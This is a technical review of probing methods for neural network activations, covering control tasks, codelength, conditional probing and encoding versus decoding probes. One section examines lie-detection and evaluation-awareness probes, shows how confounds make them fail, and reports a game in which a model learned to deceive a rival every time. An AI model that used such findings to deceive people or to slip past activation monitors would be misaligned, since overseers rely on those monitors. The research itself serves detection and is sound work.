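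On ELMo's context-free word vectors, a large probe scored 93.7% on real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% on random control tags, so accuracy alone would suggest that the vectors represent the random tags better. The online code was 173,000 bits long for the real tags and 302,000 for the random ones. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random task in eight of them, but the codelength was shorter for the real task in all ten. A second version of the method adds the bits needed to describe the probe's weights to the codelength and prunes units that don't shorten the total. On the first contextual layer, it cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

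Description length is also an answer to the argument that a network cannot add information. The compression a probe achieves can never exceed the mutual information, but the code is short only if a simple probe or a few examples are enough. Description length is therefore a serious candidate for the missing measure of how easy a concept is to extract.

Measuring description length does not remove the influence of word identity. Part-of-speech tags have a short code when word identity is easy to decode from a layer, because most words have one usual tag. Voita and Titov reported code lengths of 96,000 bits for ELMo's first contextual layer and 115,000 for its second, so the first layer again does better.

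### What the activation adds to the word

A common precaution is to probe a baseline, such as context-free word vectors, and subtract its score from the layer's. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can mislead. A layer might record part of speech only for words like "love", whose part of speech depends on the sentence. Few words in running text are ambiguous in this way, so a probe on that layer would score worse than a probe on word vectors. The difference would be negative even though the layer encodes information that the word vectors lack.

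Their remedy is to give the baseline to both probes. One probe receives the baseline vector B joined to the activation x, and the other receives B joined to a string of zeros:

score([B; x]) − score([B; 0]).

The activation now has to supply only the information that the word vector lacks, so it is not penalized for omitting what the word vector already provides.

If the score is the negative of the cross-entropy loss, the difference estimates conditional V-information. V is a chosen family of probes, such as all linear probes, and V-information measures how much the best probe in V can reduce uncertainty about the label. Unlike mutual information, it can increase as a network processes its input. Pimentel and colleagues infer that probing may be ill-founded, while Hewitt and colleagues infer that mutual information was the wrong thing to measure. On the second view, the choice of V is a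 hypothesis about the form in which the network stores the concept.

For ELMo's two contextual layers, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the gap. In RoBERTa, a later model built like BERT, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the upper layers, but conditional probing showed that only the part already present in the word vectors was fading. Conditioning on the word vectors changed the results little for sentiment and for names of people and places.

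The table below shows the four measures side by side. They come from different probes and partly from different texts, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Measure of part of speech in ELMo | First layer | Second layer | Layer favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear probe | 97.2% | 96.6% | First |
| Selectivity of the same probe | 26.0 | 31.4 | Second |
| Online codelength (shorter is better) | 96,000 bits | 115,000 bits | First |
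| Information beyond the word vector | 0.22 bits | 0.20 bits | First |

Conditional probing comes closest to answering the question Hewitt and Liang raised, because it holds word identity fixed, whereas selectivity only measures how easily a probe can read word identity. Under conditional probing, the second layer is nearly as good as the first for part of speech. Selectivity is a poor way to rank layers, though it remains useful for choosing among probes on one layer.

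Conditional probing removes only the baseline that the researcher thought of. It also doesn't count information that the activation shares with the word vector, even if the model relies on that information. Shen and colleagues instead handle correlated concepts in the encoding direction, by removing one concept at a time from the probe's inputs.

### Untrained networks and raw text

Probes on untrained language models often score surprisingly well, like those on the untrained image networks described earlier. Voita and Titov found that a part-of-speech probe scored 91.3% on ELMo's word vectors, 95.7% after the vectors passed through random contextual layers, and 97.8% after the trained first layer. Random layers mix information from neighbouring words into each word's vector, and a probe can use that information even though the layers are untrained. Codelength separated the three cases more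 clearly, at 462,000, 294,000 and 192,000 bits respectively.

The result of a random-weights control depends on which weights the researcher randomises. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) randomised all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's language model, and trained four kinds of probe to decode whether statements about animals were true. The probes reached an AUC of only 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model, so their success there relied on what the model had learned in training. But randomising all the weights also destroys the trained word vectors, so the test does not show how well the probes could do with those vectors alone.

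*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a stricter comparison, which keeps the trained word vectors and randomises only the layers above them, repeating this 100 times. It applied this to a well-known experiment by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who decoded the locations of places from a language model's activations and took this as a sign that such models contain a map of the world. In Pythia-160m, a small model, the probe did only slightly better with the trained layers than with the random ones, so most of what it recovered was already in the word vectors.

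*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) gives the likely mechanism, which is that words with similar input vectors still have similar vectors after random layers transform them. In its search for 175 interpretable features, the average score was 0.608 in a random copy of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model and 0.801 in the trained one. No feature reached the threshold of 0.75 in the random copy.

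A gap between trained and random networks shows that training affected the score, but not how. *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) studied how well a linear map could reconstruct each layer's input from its output in image networks. The researchers copied single properties of the trained weights onto random ones. Copying the trained directions (the singular vectors of the weight matrix) tended to make the input easier to recover, while copying the directions' relative strengths or how often the units fire made it harder. Training had therefore changed several properties at once, and their effects on the score were partly opposite.

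A simple baseline is a classifier trained on the text alone, without the network's activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) probed for the kind of thinking a question demands, using six levels from an educational taxonomy. A classifier given only weighted word counts identified the level 73% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. A probe on such data has to beat 73% before its accuracy is evidence about the model.

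Some probes do outperform classifiers that see only the text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes to decode three kinds of capability that a request calls for. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B got all three right 60% of the time, compared with 36–39% for three text-only classifiers.

### Shuffled labels, a weaker control

Many recent studies of large language models cite Hewitt and Liang but run an easier test. They shuffle the labels across the training examples, retrain the probe, and report that its accuracy falls to chance. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for 13 models on a task with three possible answers, and average accuracy fell to 0.332. This drop was almost inevitable, because labels shuffled example by example follow no rule, so nothing the probe memorises can help it with new examples. In a control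 task, each word keeps the same random label wherever it occurs, so memorising the labels also helps on the test data.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that shuffling the labels checks whether a score could arise from the balance of labels or the fitting procedure, but a separate test on the text is needed to show how much surface wording predicts. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), for example, a probe identified with 63.6% accuracy which of ten emotions a description conveyed. It beat the shuffled control by 53 points but a classifier using word counts by only 9 points.

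*Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) reports a "selectivity" of 0.469 for its nationality probe, but this is the probe's accuracy of 0.968 minus a shuffled-label score of 0.499. The paper's text baseline scored 0.371, below the shuffled-label score, so it was probably too weak to show much about the wording.

A few studies have adapted the original control task more carefully. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would recover the answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could score well using only position. One control therefore gave every state at the same position the same random label, which a probe could learn only by identifying the position. Another shuffled the true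 labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were using information besides position.

Random labels are not always the right control. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, argues that control tasks do not apply where a probe cannot memorise the label from the word. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) notes that a probe has little room to be too flexible when its direction is the difference of two averages, applied unchanged to new data. It compares such directions with random directions and with directions computed from randomised labels, and says that research on probe directions mostly lacks such controls.

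### Probes for lying and for awareness of being tested

AI developers want to detect from a model's activations whether it is lying, or whether it has noticed that it is being tested and might behave differently in ordinary use. Probes for these concepts are usually linear and do well on held-out data. The most damaging recent findings concern properties that correlate with the concept in the training data, a problem that random labels cannot expose.

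Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish testing from ordinary use. As is standard, the examples of testing were questions from well-known benchmarks, and the examples of ordinary use were messages from real users. Both sets had the same distribution of lengths. The probe labelled 98.8% of the benchmark questions as tests. When another model rewrote the users' messages as multiple-choice or structured word problems, the probe labelled 94.5% of those as tests too. Rewriting the messages in a formal academic tone, without the rigid layout, had almost no effect, so the probe had learned to recognise the layout of test questions.

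When the training data included tests and user messages in both formats, the error on the rewritten messages fell from 94.5% to 7.2%. The evidence for this fix is weaker than the evidence for the original criticism, because Devbunova took the training and test examples from the same four collections, and the new probe may partly detect which collection an example came from. The study also covers only one model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by using 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, and applies the resulting direction to entirely different datasets. The prompts in each pair still differ in whether they mention a test, so the direction may respond partly to words about testing.

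Some lie detectors have also failed control tests. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examined eight probes from earlier work on three models. The researchers collected true answers that each model gave as a normal assistant and false answers that it gave when told to play a role, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes separated the two with an AUC between 0.86 and 0.94. But only the false answers came with a role-playing instruction, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. When both kinds of answer followed the same role-playing instruction, one probe's AUC fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and another's from 0.901 to 0.328, while two others hardly changed.

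A further test separated truth from obedience. The model was told to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The probes then compared "(13)", which is correct but disobeys the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but obeys it. All but one of the earlier probes ranked such answers backwards, with AUCs from 0.032 to 0.393. The exception scored 0.956, but it had ranked true and false answers backwards on the ordinary role-play data. These probes had been detecting whether the model obeyed instructions, which nearly always coincided with honesty in their training data.

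von Klinski and colleagues then trained a linear probe on data that included instructions to answer falsely, so that truth and obedience came apart. It scored 1.000 on the bracket test, as one would expect from its design. The better evidence is its score of 0.976 on the role-play answers with shared instructions, since it had seen no such role-play in training. They do not claim to have found every confound. On the newer Gemma 4 model, one of the earlier probes passed all the tests for specific confounds almost perfectly and still scored 0.171 on role-play.

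A truth probe can score far below 0.5 while the activations still encode the truth, so a low score does not show that the model has hidden or discarded it. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game in which a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and earns a reward for reporting it correctly to an ally and falsely to a rival. One version of Gemma-2-9B learned to deceive the rival every time. A truth probe fitted only on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe fitted on both kinds had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations.

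With an ally, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always identical, so a probe fitted to one is also fitted to the other. With a rival, the two are always opposite, so the probe's AUCs for the truth and for the required answer must add up to 1. A score of 0.006 for the truth is therefore a score of 0.994 for the required answer. The second probe had about twice as many training examples. Also, the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt. Neither point weakens the conclusion that the information had not disappeared.

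Jayabahu also found that refitting a probe for each condition can create differences between conditions. Across 14 variants of the instructions to Llama-3.1-8B, refitted probes had AUCs on rival conversations ranging from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some instructions had reversed the model's representation of truth. A probe fitted once and kept fixed had AUCs between 0.875 and 1.000.

### Selective probes for concepts that a network ignores

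Even a probe that passes these checks may decode a concept that the network never uses. For example, Ravichander and colleagues trained one network on data that made tense useless for its task and another on data that did not. Probes that could not rely on memorised words decoded tense almost equally well from both networks.

Selectivity can be just as high when the network does depend on the concept. *Refit the Probe* trained small networks on tasks such as tracking whether a running count is odd or even. Control probes on shuffled labels scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, and the real probes scored at least 99.97%, so selectivity was close to the maximum for a probe with two possible answers. The evidence that those networks relied on the decoded information came from the erasure experiment described earlier.

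## How an encoding probe works and what it found

The checks described so far show how far to trust one decoding score. They do not make scores for different concepts comparable, because picking one speaker out of about 250 is a different task from picking one speech sound out of about 40. An encoding probe puts concepts on a common scale by measuring how well each one explains variation in the same activations.

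### Matching the direction to the question

Ivanova and colleagues argue that researchers should choose between encoding and decoding based on what they want to find out. A decoder is suited to testing whether the activations predict a concept at all, or whether later layers could easily extract it. Researchers can use either method to prepare an intervention, because an encoder can find single units that respond strongly to a concept and a decoder can find a concept spread across a whole layer.

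Ivanova and colleagues recommend an encoder for comparing sets of features. Two sets may be equally easy to decode, but if one explains more of the variance in the activations, they consider it closer to the network's own representation. If phonetic features predicted a layer's activations better than syntactic features did, they would call the layer more of a phonetic processor than a syntactic one.

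*Representational models*, a paper on brain imaging, also finds decoding poorly suited to such comparisons. A classifier reduces the distance between two activity patterns to a series of right and wrong guesses, which loses information. Decoding also tests only the features the researcher chose to decode, whereas a full model of a representation predicts how decodable every linear feature should be.

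Ivanova and colleagues warn that a richer set of features will usually fit better, whatever its merits. A list of every letter in a sentence would almost certainly predict activations better than a few syntactic labels, but it would reveal little about how the network represents language.

### Fitting the probe, then removing a set

Shen and colleagues describe each moment of speech with five sets of features:

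| Feature set | Contents |
|---|---|
| Acoustics | 25 measurements of the sound, such as pitch and loudness, taken every 20 milliseconds |
| Phonetics | The probability of each speech sound at that moment |
| Speaker | One column per speaker, set to 1 for the person talking and 0 for everyone else |
| Syntax | Part of speech, grammatical relation, depth in the syntax tree, total depth of the tree, position of the word, length of the sentence |
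| Lexicon | The word's fastText vector, 100 numbers |

The recordings come from 100 hours of audiobooks. The speech model wav2vec2 computes one activation for each short frame of audio, and the researchers sampled up to 15 frames from each utterance, leaving out silence. This gave about 230,000 pairs of features and activations. For BERT, they sampled up to 10 tokens from each utterance's text, which gave about 180,000 pairs. They fitted the probes on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest, with every speaker in both parts.

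The procedure at each layer has four steps. The researchers join all the feature sets into one long vector y and fit a ridge regression, which chooses a and B to minimise

Σ‖x − a − By‖² + α‖B‖².

They pick the penalty α by cross-validation from nine values between 0.001 and 100,000. Next they compute the unexplained variance on the test data. Then they delete the columns of one set, A, and fit a new probe from scratch, choosing α again. Finally they take the difference:

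contribution of A = UV(without A) − UV(full) = R²(full) − R²(without A),

where UV is the unexplained variance.

It matters that they refit the probe, because setting A's columns to zero in the fitted probe would leave the other weights at the values that worked best alongside A. A new probe can use the remaining sets to explain as much as they can, so the gap measures what A alone supplies. Sampling error in these gaps is small. When Shen and colleagues repeated the sampling with ten more random seeds, the 95% confidence intervals were less than 0.002 wide.

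### Unique and shared variance

A small example shows what the gap includes and what it omits. It uses the activation at the blank in sentences like "The man with the children ___ at us" and two concepts, whether the subject is plural and whether the noun nearest the blank is plural. If each noun is plural half the time and the two match in number in 80% of the sentences, the concepts, coded as +1 and −1, have a correlation of 0.6.

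Suppose the activations have a total variance of 100 units. The subject's grammatical number shifts them along one direction, which produces 20 units. The nearest noun's number shifts them along a perpendicular direction, which produces 5. The other 75 come from unrelated properties of the sentence.

| Concepts given to the probe | Variance explained | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 25.0% | 0.750 |
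| Subject only | 21.8% | 0.782 |
| Nearest noun only | 12.2% | 0.878 |

A probe given only the nearest noun explains 12.2 units, although that noun produces only 5. The subject produces the other 7.2 units (0.6² × 20), which the probe can explain because the nearest noun usually matches the subject.

Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, give the standard formulas for separating the parts:

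unique(A) = R²(A and B) − R²(B)

shared(A, B) = R²(A) + R²(B) − R²(A and B).

In the example, the subject's unique variance is 25 − 12.2 = 12.8 units and the nearest noun's is 25 − 21.8 = 3.2. The two share 21.8 + 12.2 − 25 = 9 units. Shen and colleagues measure a concept's contribution by its unique variance, so the 9 shared units count for neither concept.

If the two concepts agree in 95% of the sentences, their correlation rises to 0.9. The unique parts fall to 3.8 and 0.95 units and the shared part grows to 20.25, although the network responds to each concept as before. A small gap can therefore mean that the concept has little effect on the activations, or that it rarely differs from another concept in the data.

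Shared variance can make it impossible to tell which features a brain area represents. Lescroart, Stansbury and Gallant (2015), in *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models*, recorded brain activity while people looked at 1,386 photographs, to find out what certain areas that respond to scenes represent. The candidates were the amount of coarse and fine detail at each orientation, the distance to the main objects, and the kinds of object in view. All three predicted the activity, but most of the variance they explained was shared, and Lescroart and colleagues concluded that there was no good basis for preferring any of them. More photographs of the same kind would probably not help, because choosing between the candidates requires photographs in which detail, distance and content vary separately.

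The shared part can be negative. If the subject and the nearest noun pushed the activations in opposite directions along a single line, then at a correlation of 0.6 they would together explain only 13 units. Their unique parts would still be 12.8 and 3.2, leaving −3 for the shared part. Each concept partly cancels the other's effect, so a probe that receives only one of them underestimates that concept's effect. Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, warn that large negative shares are hard to interpret. They also note that a full division among m sets has 2^m − 1 parts, or 31 for the five sets here. Shen and colleagues keep the analysis manageable by removing only one or two sets at a time.

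### Speakers and speech sounds

Decoding suggests that speaker identity is prominent in the basic wav2vec2 model, which was trained on unlabelled recordings. The balanced accuracies mentioned earlier, 94.5% for speakers and 70.3% for speech sounds, came from the best layer for each, layers 12 and 9 respectively. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy over classes so that common ones do not dominate.) The difference was larger at layer 12, where the probe for speech sounds reached only 46.3%.

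The encoding probe gave the opposite order. Removing the phonetic features raised the unexplained variance more than removing speaker identity did, and removing the acoustic features had a larger effect than removing speaker identity at every layer. Speaker identity is easy to decode from an activation, but it explains less of the variation between activations than the sound being spoken does.

This result might have come from correlation between the feature sets, since a speaker's voice affects pitch and other acoustic measurements. Shen and colleagues therefore checked how well the other sets predict the speaker. A linear classifier given both acoustic and phonetic features identified the right speaker 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.4% for always guessing the most common speaker. The sets do overlap, but the overlap seems too small to explain the whole difference.

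The paper also compared two versions of the model that had further training. In the version tuned to transcribe speech, the speaker contributed less than in the basic model, and in the upper layers phonetics contributed more and acoustics less. This makes sense because this version has to transcribe the same words whoever says them. Tuning had the same effect in larger models and in HuBERT, a different speech model.

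The version tuned to identify speakers changed much more. In layers 9 to 12, the full probe left very little variance unexplained. From about layer 7 upwards, removing phonetics or acoustics made almost no difference, while removing the speaker pushed the unexplained variance close to 1, so knowing who was talking was nearly enough to predict the whole activation. A decoding probe could still identify speech sounds in these layers well above the baseline. Each speaker's activations must therefore have been close together, with only small differences that depended on the sound.

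This result may not be typical. Shen and colleagues tuned the model on the same 100-hour collection that supplied the frames for probing, so it had already learned to tell those speakers apart. They also tested a publicly available wav2vec2 model that other researchers had tuned to identify speakers in a different collection, VoxCeleb. Its results were much like the basic model's. Shen and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar recordings or differences in the tuning process may explain this. So training a network to identify speakers does not always make speaker identity dominate its activations.

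### Words and syntax

Syntactic features overlap more with the words themselves, a problem that conditional probing addresses for decoders. Shen and colleagues addressed it for their encoding probe by giving the probe both word vectors and syntactic features, then removing each in turn.

In BERT, the basic wav2vec2 and the wav2vec2 tuned for transcription, removing the word vectors worsened reconstruction more than removing the syntactic features did. Removing the syntactic features also worsened it in all three models, so they explained variance that the word vectors could not. Word vectors and syntactic features both contributed more in BERT than in the speech models. Tuning wav2vec2 for transcription made its activations somewhat harder to reconstruct overall, but increased the contributions of both.

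Shen and colleagues conclude that these models encode syntactic information beyond what words alone explain. That is probably true, but the gap is weaker evidence for it than it appears. A word's identity usually determines its part of speech, yet a linear classifier could recover the part of speech from the fastText vectors only 62.8% of the time. The vectors therefore don't fully capture which word was present, and part-of-speech labels may explain some variance that is due to the word's identity.

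The syntactic set also includes the word's position and the length of the sentence, which the fastText vectors barely predict (R² of about 0.01). BERT adds a vector for the token's position to its input, so position would shape its activations even if it had learned no grammar. A separate test that removed only position and length would show how much of the set's contribution comes from grammar.

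### Whether a richer description wins automatically

The feature sets differ greatly in size, so the earlier warning about richer sets applies here. Deleting a set makes the probe smaller, which might be enough to make it do worse. To test this, Shen and colleagues kept the set's columns but shuffled their rows, pairing each activation with features from another moment. The probe then had as many inputs as before, but the shuffled set carried no information about the activation. The results closely matched those from deletion, so extra columns do not help unless they are informative.

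A second check reduced the information in the 100-number word vectors by compressing them with principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions along which the vectors vary most. In the basic wav2vec2, word vectors cut to 25 numbers, the size of the acoustic set, kept on average about 57% of their original contribution. Cut to 10 numbers, they kept about 29%.

A concept's contribution therefore depends on how fully the researcher describes it, and nobody knows how many numbers should describe a word's meaning or a sentence's syntax for the comparison to be fair. This makes it doubtful that words matter more than syntax. A fuller description of syntax might have closed the gap, or a more compressed description of words might have reversed it. But compression also discards facts about the words, so the description's smaller size does not fully explain the lost 43%.

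This objection is weaker against the comparison of speakers with speech sounds. The speaker set contributed less even though it has the most columns, one for each of about 250 people. English has only about 40 distinct speech sounds, and the acoustic set has 25 columns. How the columns are coded still matters. Phonetic features explained more when they gave the probability of every sound than when they indicated only one sound at a time.

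Shen and colleagues put more weight on comparing the same feature set across models. Because the features are the same for each model, the richness of the feature set cannot explain why speaker identity contributes less after training for transcription. But each score is a share of that model's own total variance, which complicates the comparison. Suppose speech sounds account for 10 of 100 units of variance. If further training removed 50 units of unrelated variance, their share would rise to 20% without any change in how the model represents them.

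The ridge penalty can also introduce bias. Dupré la Tour and colleagues point out that ordinary ridge regression applies one penalty to every feature set, although a small, informative set and a large, noisy one need different amounts. Banded ridge regression gives each set its own penalty, replacing α‖B‖² with a sum of terms αᵢ‖Bᵢ‖². It can then shrink a set's weights almost to zero if the set doesn't help predict new data. When two sets are identical, though, the division between them may depend on arbitrary details such as where the fitting started.

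Shimizu and colleagues used the banded version to predict brain recordings, where they had only 7,200 time points. For the same kind of analysis, Lescroart and colleagues avoided penalties because a penalty makes the division into unique and shared parts harder to interpret. The problem is probably minor for Shen and colleagues, who had well over 100,000 training examples and only a few hundred columns.

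### Effects that differ from word to word

A linear encoding probe adds up the effects of its inputs. If the inputs are labels for the word and the part of speech, this method assumes that turning a noun into a verb shifts the activation by the same amount and in the same direction for every word. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on six language models with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

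They selected 78 words, such as "walk", that occurred at least ten times as a noun and ten times as a verb. For each word i in each class c, they averaged the activations and split the average into four parts:

M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c).

Here μ is the overall average, α(i) is what the word has in common across both uses, and β(c) is the shift common to all nouns or all verbs. The interaction, γ(i, c), is what is specific to a word in one class, such as "walk" as a verb. Every word appears in both classes and counts equally, so word and class are uncorrelated and share no variance. The researchers did the same with 49 nouns that occurred both as subjects and as objects.

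| Source | Share of the variation between activations |
|---|---|
| Word | 19–38% |
| Grammatical class | 1–3% |
| Interaction of word and class | 2–8% |
| Everything else in the context | 56–72% |

For nouns and verbs, the interaction was larger than the effect of class itself. An additive probe would attribute only 1–3% to grammatical class and leave the interaction unexplained, even though the interaction also depends on whether the word is a noun or a verb.

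To confirm this, Houghton and colleagues removed the shift that all words share and trained a separate decoding probe for each word. In the largest model of each family, the probes still distinguished noun uses from verb uses with average accuracies of 90% and 94%, where chance was 50%. They distinguished subjects from objects with accuracies of 80% and 84%. Much of the information about grammatical class was therefore stored differently for different words.

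Some interaction may come from the architecture as well as from the language. Houghton and colleagues trained small nonlinear networks on an artificial language with no interactions, and 45% of the runs still showed a small but detectable interaction, compared with the 5% expected by chance. An encoding probe can allow for interactions if it has an extra column for each combination of word and class, but it then needs enough examples of every combination.

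Houghton and colleagues also divided each number in the activation by its standard deviation before the analysis. In transformers, a few of these numbers vary far more than the rest. Unexplained variance sums the squared errors across all of them, so without this step a probe's score could depend mainly on how well it predicts those few.

### Equivalent descriptions and the limits of observation

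An encoding probe can also predict activations well from concepts that the network does not represent separately. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn against the feature fallacy, Jörn Diedrichsen's term for treating a model's success as evidence for its particular features. In the earlier example, the researcher could replace the two concepts with their sum and their difference. The sum shows how many nouns are plural, and the difference shows which noun is plural when only one is.

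A linear probe with these new inputs makes exactly the same predictions and still explains 25 units. But the sum contributes 20 units and the difference 5, with nothing shared. The original inputs contributed 12.8 and 3.2 units individually and shared another 9. The activations give no reason to prefer either description. A ridge penalty narrows the range of equivalent descriptions, but infinitely many remain. Omitted concepts cause a related problem, because the probe attributes their effects to any included concepts that correlate with them.

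Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their probe is only observational and cannot show what role a feature plays in the network's computations. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured both the variance and the behaviour in four models that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. The researchers kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name a different object within reach. In simulation, the arm still went for the original object in 86.5–98.3% of trials, and for the newly named one in at most 13%.

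Linear probes on two of these models identified the newly named object almost perfectly from the activations for the instruction. Jiang and colleagues then broke the activations into 12 components and computed how much of each component's variance the scene and the named object uniquely explained. Training each model on the robot tasks had increased the scene's unique share and reduced the named object's at every layer they analysed from the second onwards.

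Here the unique variance matched the robots' behaviour better than decoding accuracy did, because the scene had come to dominate the activations and the robots acted on the scene. But Jiang and colleagues do not claim that one caused the other. To test this, researchers would have to change how the network represents the named object and see whether the arm reaches for something else.

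## How the two directions are related in linear models

A linear decoding probe and a linear encoding probe for the same concept each have one weight for every number in the activation. For BERT, each probe has 768 weights, so the two probes give two directions in the same space. The decoding probe's weights are called the *filter* because the probe multiplies the activation by them to estimate the concept. The encoding probe's weights are called the *pattern*, and they show how much each number in the activation changes when the concept changes.

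The filter and the pattern usually point in different directions, even when both probes fit the data as well as possible. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues explained this to brain researchers in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). Brain researchers often took large classifier weights as a sign that a brain region was involved in a task, and Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut out the wrong tissue. Researchers make the same mistake if they assume that a probe's weights point in the direction in which a language model stores the concept.

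### Weight on a channel that carries no information

Haufe and colleagues give an example with only two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which they call channels. These could be readings from two electrodes or two of the numbers in an activation. The channels average (1.5, 0) in one class and (−1.5, 0) in the other. Within each class, the readings scatter around the average with the same covariance matrix:

Σ_W = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15].

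The variance is 1.02 for x₁ and 0.15 for x₂. Their covariance is −0.30, so when x₁ is above its class average, x₂ is usually below its own.

Since x₂ averages 0 in both classes, it is no help by itself in telling them apart. Yet the best possible classifier gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁:

| Score | Gap between class averages | Variance within each class | Correlation with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
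| x₁ | 3 | 1.02 | 0.83 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| x₁ + 2x₂ | 3 | 0.42 | 0.92 |

(The 0.04 is chance variation in the sample.)

The second channel helps because it shares noise with the first. When x₂ is 0.1 above its average, x₁ is on average 0.2 below its class average, since −0.30/0.15 = −2. Adding 2x₂ to x₁ cancels this shared noise. The gap between the class averages stays at 3, but the noise around each one shrinks, so the error rate falls from about 7% to 1% if the noise is Gaussian.

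Suppose noise has pushed a reading from the negative class up to x₁ = 0.3. Using x₁ alone, we would assign it to the positive class. But x₂ is probably low, say −0.5, so x₁ + 2x₂ = 0.3 + 2 × (−0.5) = −0.7, which correctly places the reading in the negative class.

The filter is therefore (1, 2), while the pattern is (1, 0) because the concept changes only x₁. The angle between them is 63 degrees. Adding the filter to an activation would mostly change x₂, which the concept doesn't affect. Xun's test had this weakness because it added a probe's weights to the activations.

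Haufe and colleagues also describe a simpler case, in which one electrode records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the filter is (1, −1). The two weights are equally large, even though the second electrode doesn't record the signal. From the weights alone, one can infer only that at least one electrode records it. A filter can also give a small weight to a channel that contains the signal, or a weight with the opposite sign to the concept's effect on that channel.

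### Converting one direction into the other

The relation between the two directions follows from fitting both probes by least squares. Let x and y be the activation and the concept after subtracting their averages, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations. The best weights are

pattern: a = Cov(x, y) / Var(y)

filter: w = Σ⁻¹ Cov(x, y).

Cov(x, y) is a list of the covariances between the concept and each number in the activation. The encoding probe has one input, the concept, so it can fit each of the 768 numbers separately. The decoding probe has 768 inputs that overlap, and Σ⁻¹ corrects for the overlap. Ignoring scale, which does not affect direction,

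w ∝ Σ⁻¹a and a ∝ Σw.

To check this on the example, we need the covariance over both classes together. The separation between the classes adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of x₁, so Σ = [3.27, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]. Multiplying by the filter gives

Σw = (3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2, −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2) = (2.67, 0),

which is the pattern's direction. In the opposite direction, applying the inverse of Σ to (1, 0) gives a multiple of (1, 2).

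The within-class covariance Σ_W gives the same filter direction as the total covariance, because the two matrices differ only by the variance that the concept produces along the pattern. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) applies this algebra to language models and gives the version for classes of unequal size.

For several concepts at once, Haufe and colleagues put the filters in the columns of a matrix W and the patterns in the columns of a matrix A. Their general formula is

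A = Σ W Σ_ŝ⁻¹,

where ŝ = Wᵀx is the list of the decoding probes' outputs and Σ_ŝ is the covariance matrix of those outputs. They prove that this is the only linear encoding model whose errors are uncorrelated with the outputs. A researcher would get the same A by fitting an encoding probe with the decoding probes' outputs as its inputs. The conversion therefore needs no labels, so it also works for filters from unsupervised methods. If the decoder is nonlinear, the formula no longer applies, but one can still fit an encoding model to its outputs.

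The filter and the pattern point in the same direction when the pattern lies along a principal axis of the activations, because multiplying it by Σ then changes only its length. This can happen by chance for one concept, but it happens for every concept only if the covariance is isotropic, meaning that the activations vary equally in all directions.

Removing the correlations between channels does not guarantee that the filter and the pattern point in the same direction. Suppose a concept raises two channels equally, and their noise is independent but has a variance of 1 in one and 4 in the other. The pattern is (1, 1), but the filter gives the quieter channel four times as much weight as the noisier one. Transformer activations are far from isotropic, because a few channels vary much more than the rest.

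### The difference of means is the pattern

When a concept has two values, researchers can compute the pattern without fitting a probe. Let y be +1 for half the examples and −1 for the other half, so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. Then

a = Cov(x, y) = ½μ₊ − ½μ₋ = ½(μ₊ − μ₋),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the two classes. The difference of means is therefore the pattern, apart from a factor of one half that arises because y rises by 2 between the classes. In Haufe and colleagues' example, it is (3, 0). Unequal classes change the scale of Cov(x, y) but not its direction.

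Estimating the pattern requires only two averages, but estimating the filter requires inverting a covariance matrix. That matrix has almost 600,000 entries for BERT and many millions for larger models. Sadeghi and Becker point out that when there are fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the researcher has to add a penalty before computing a filter.

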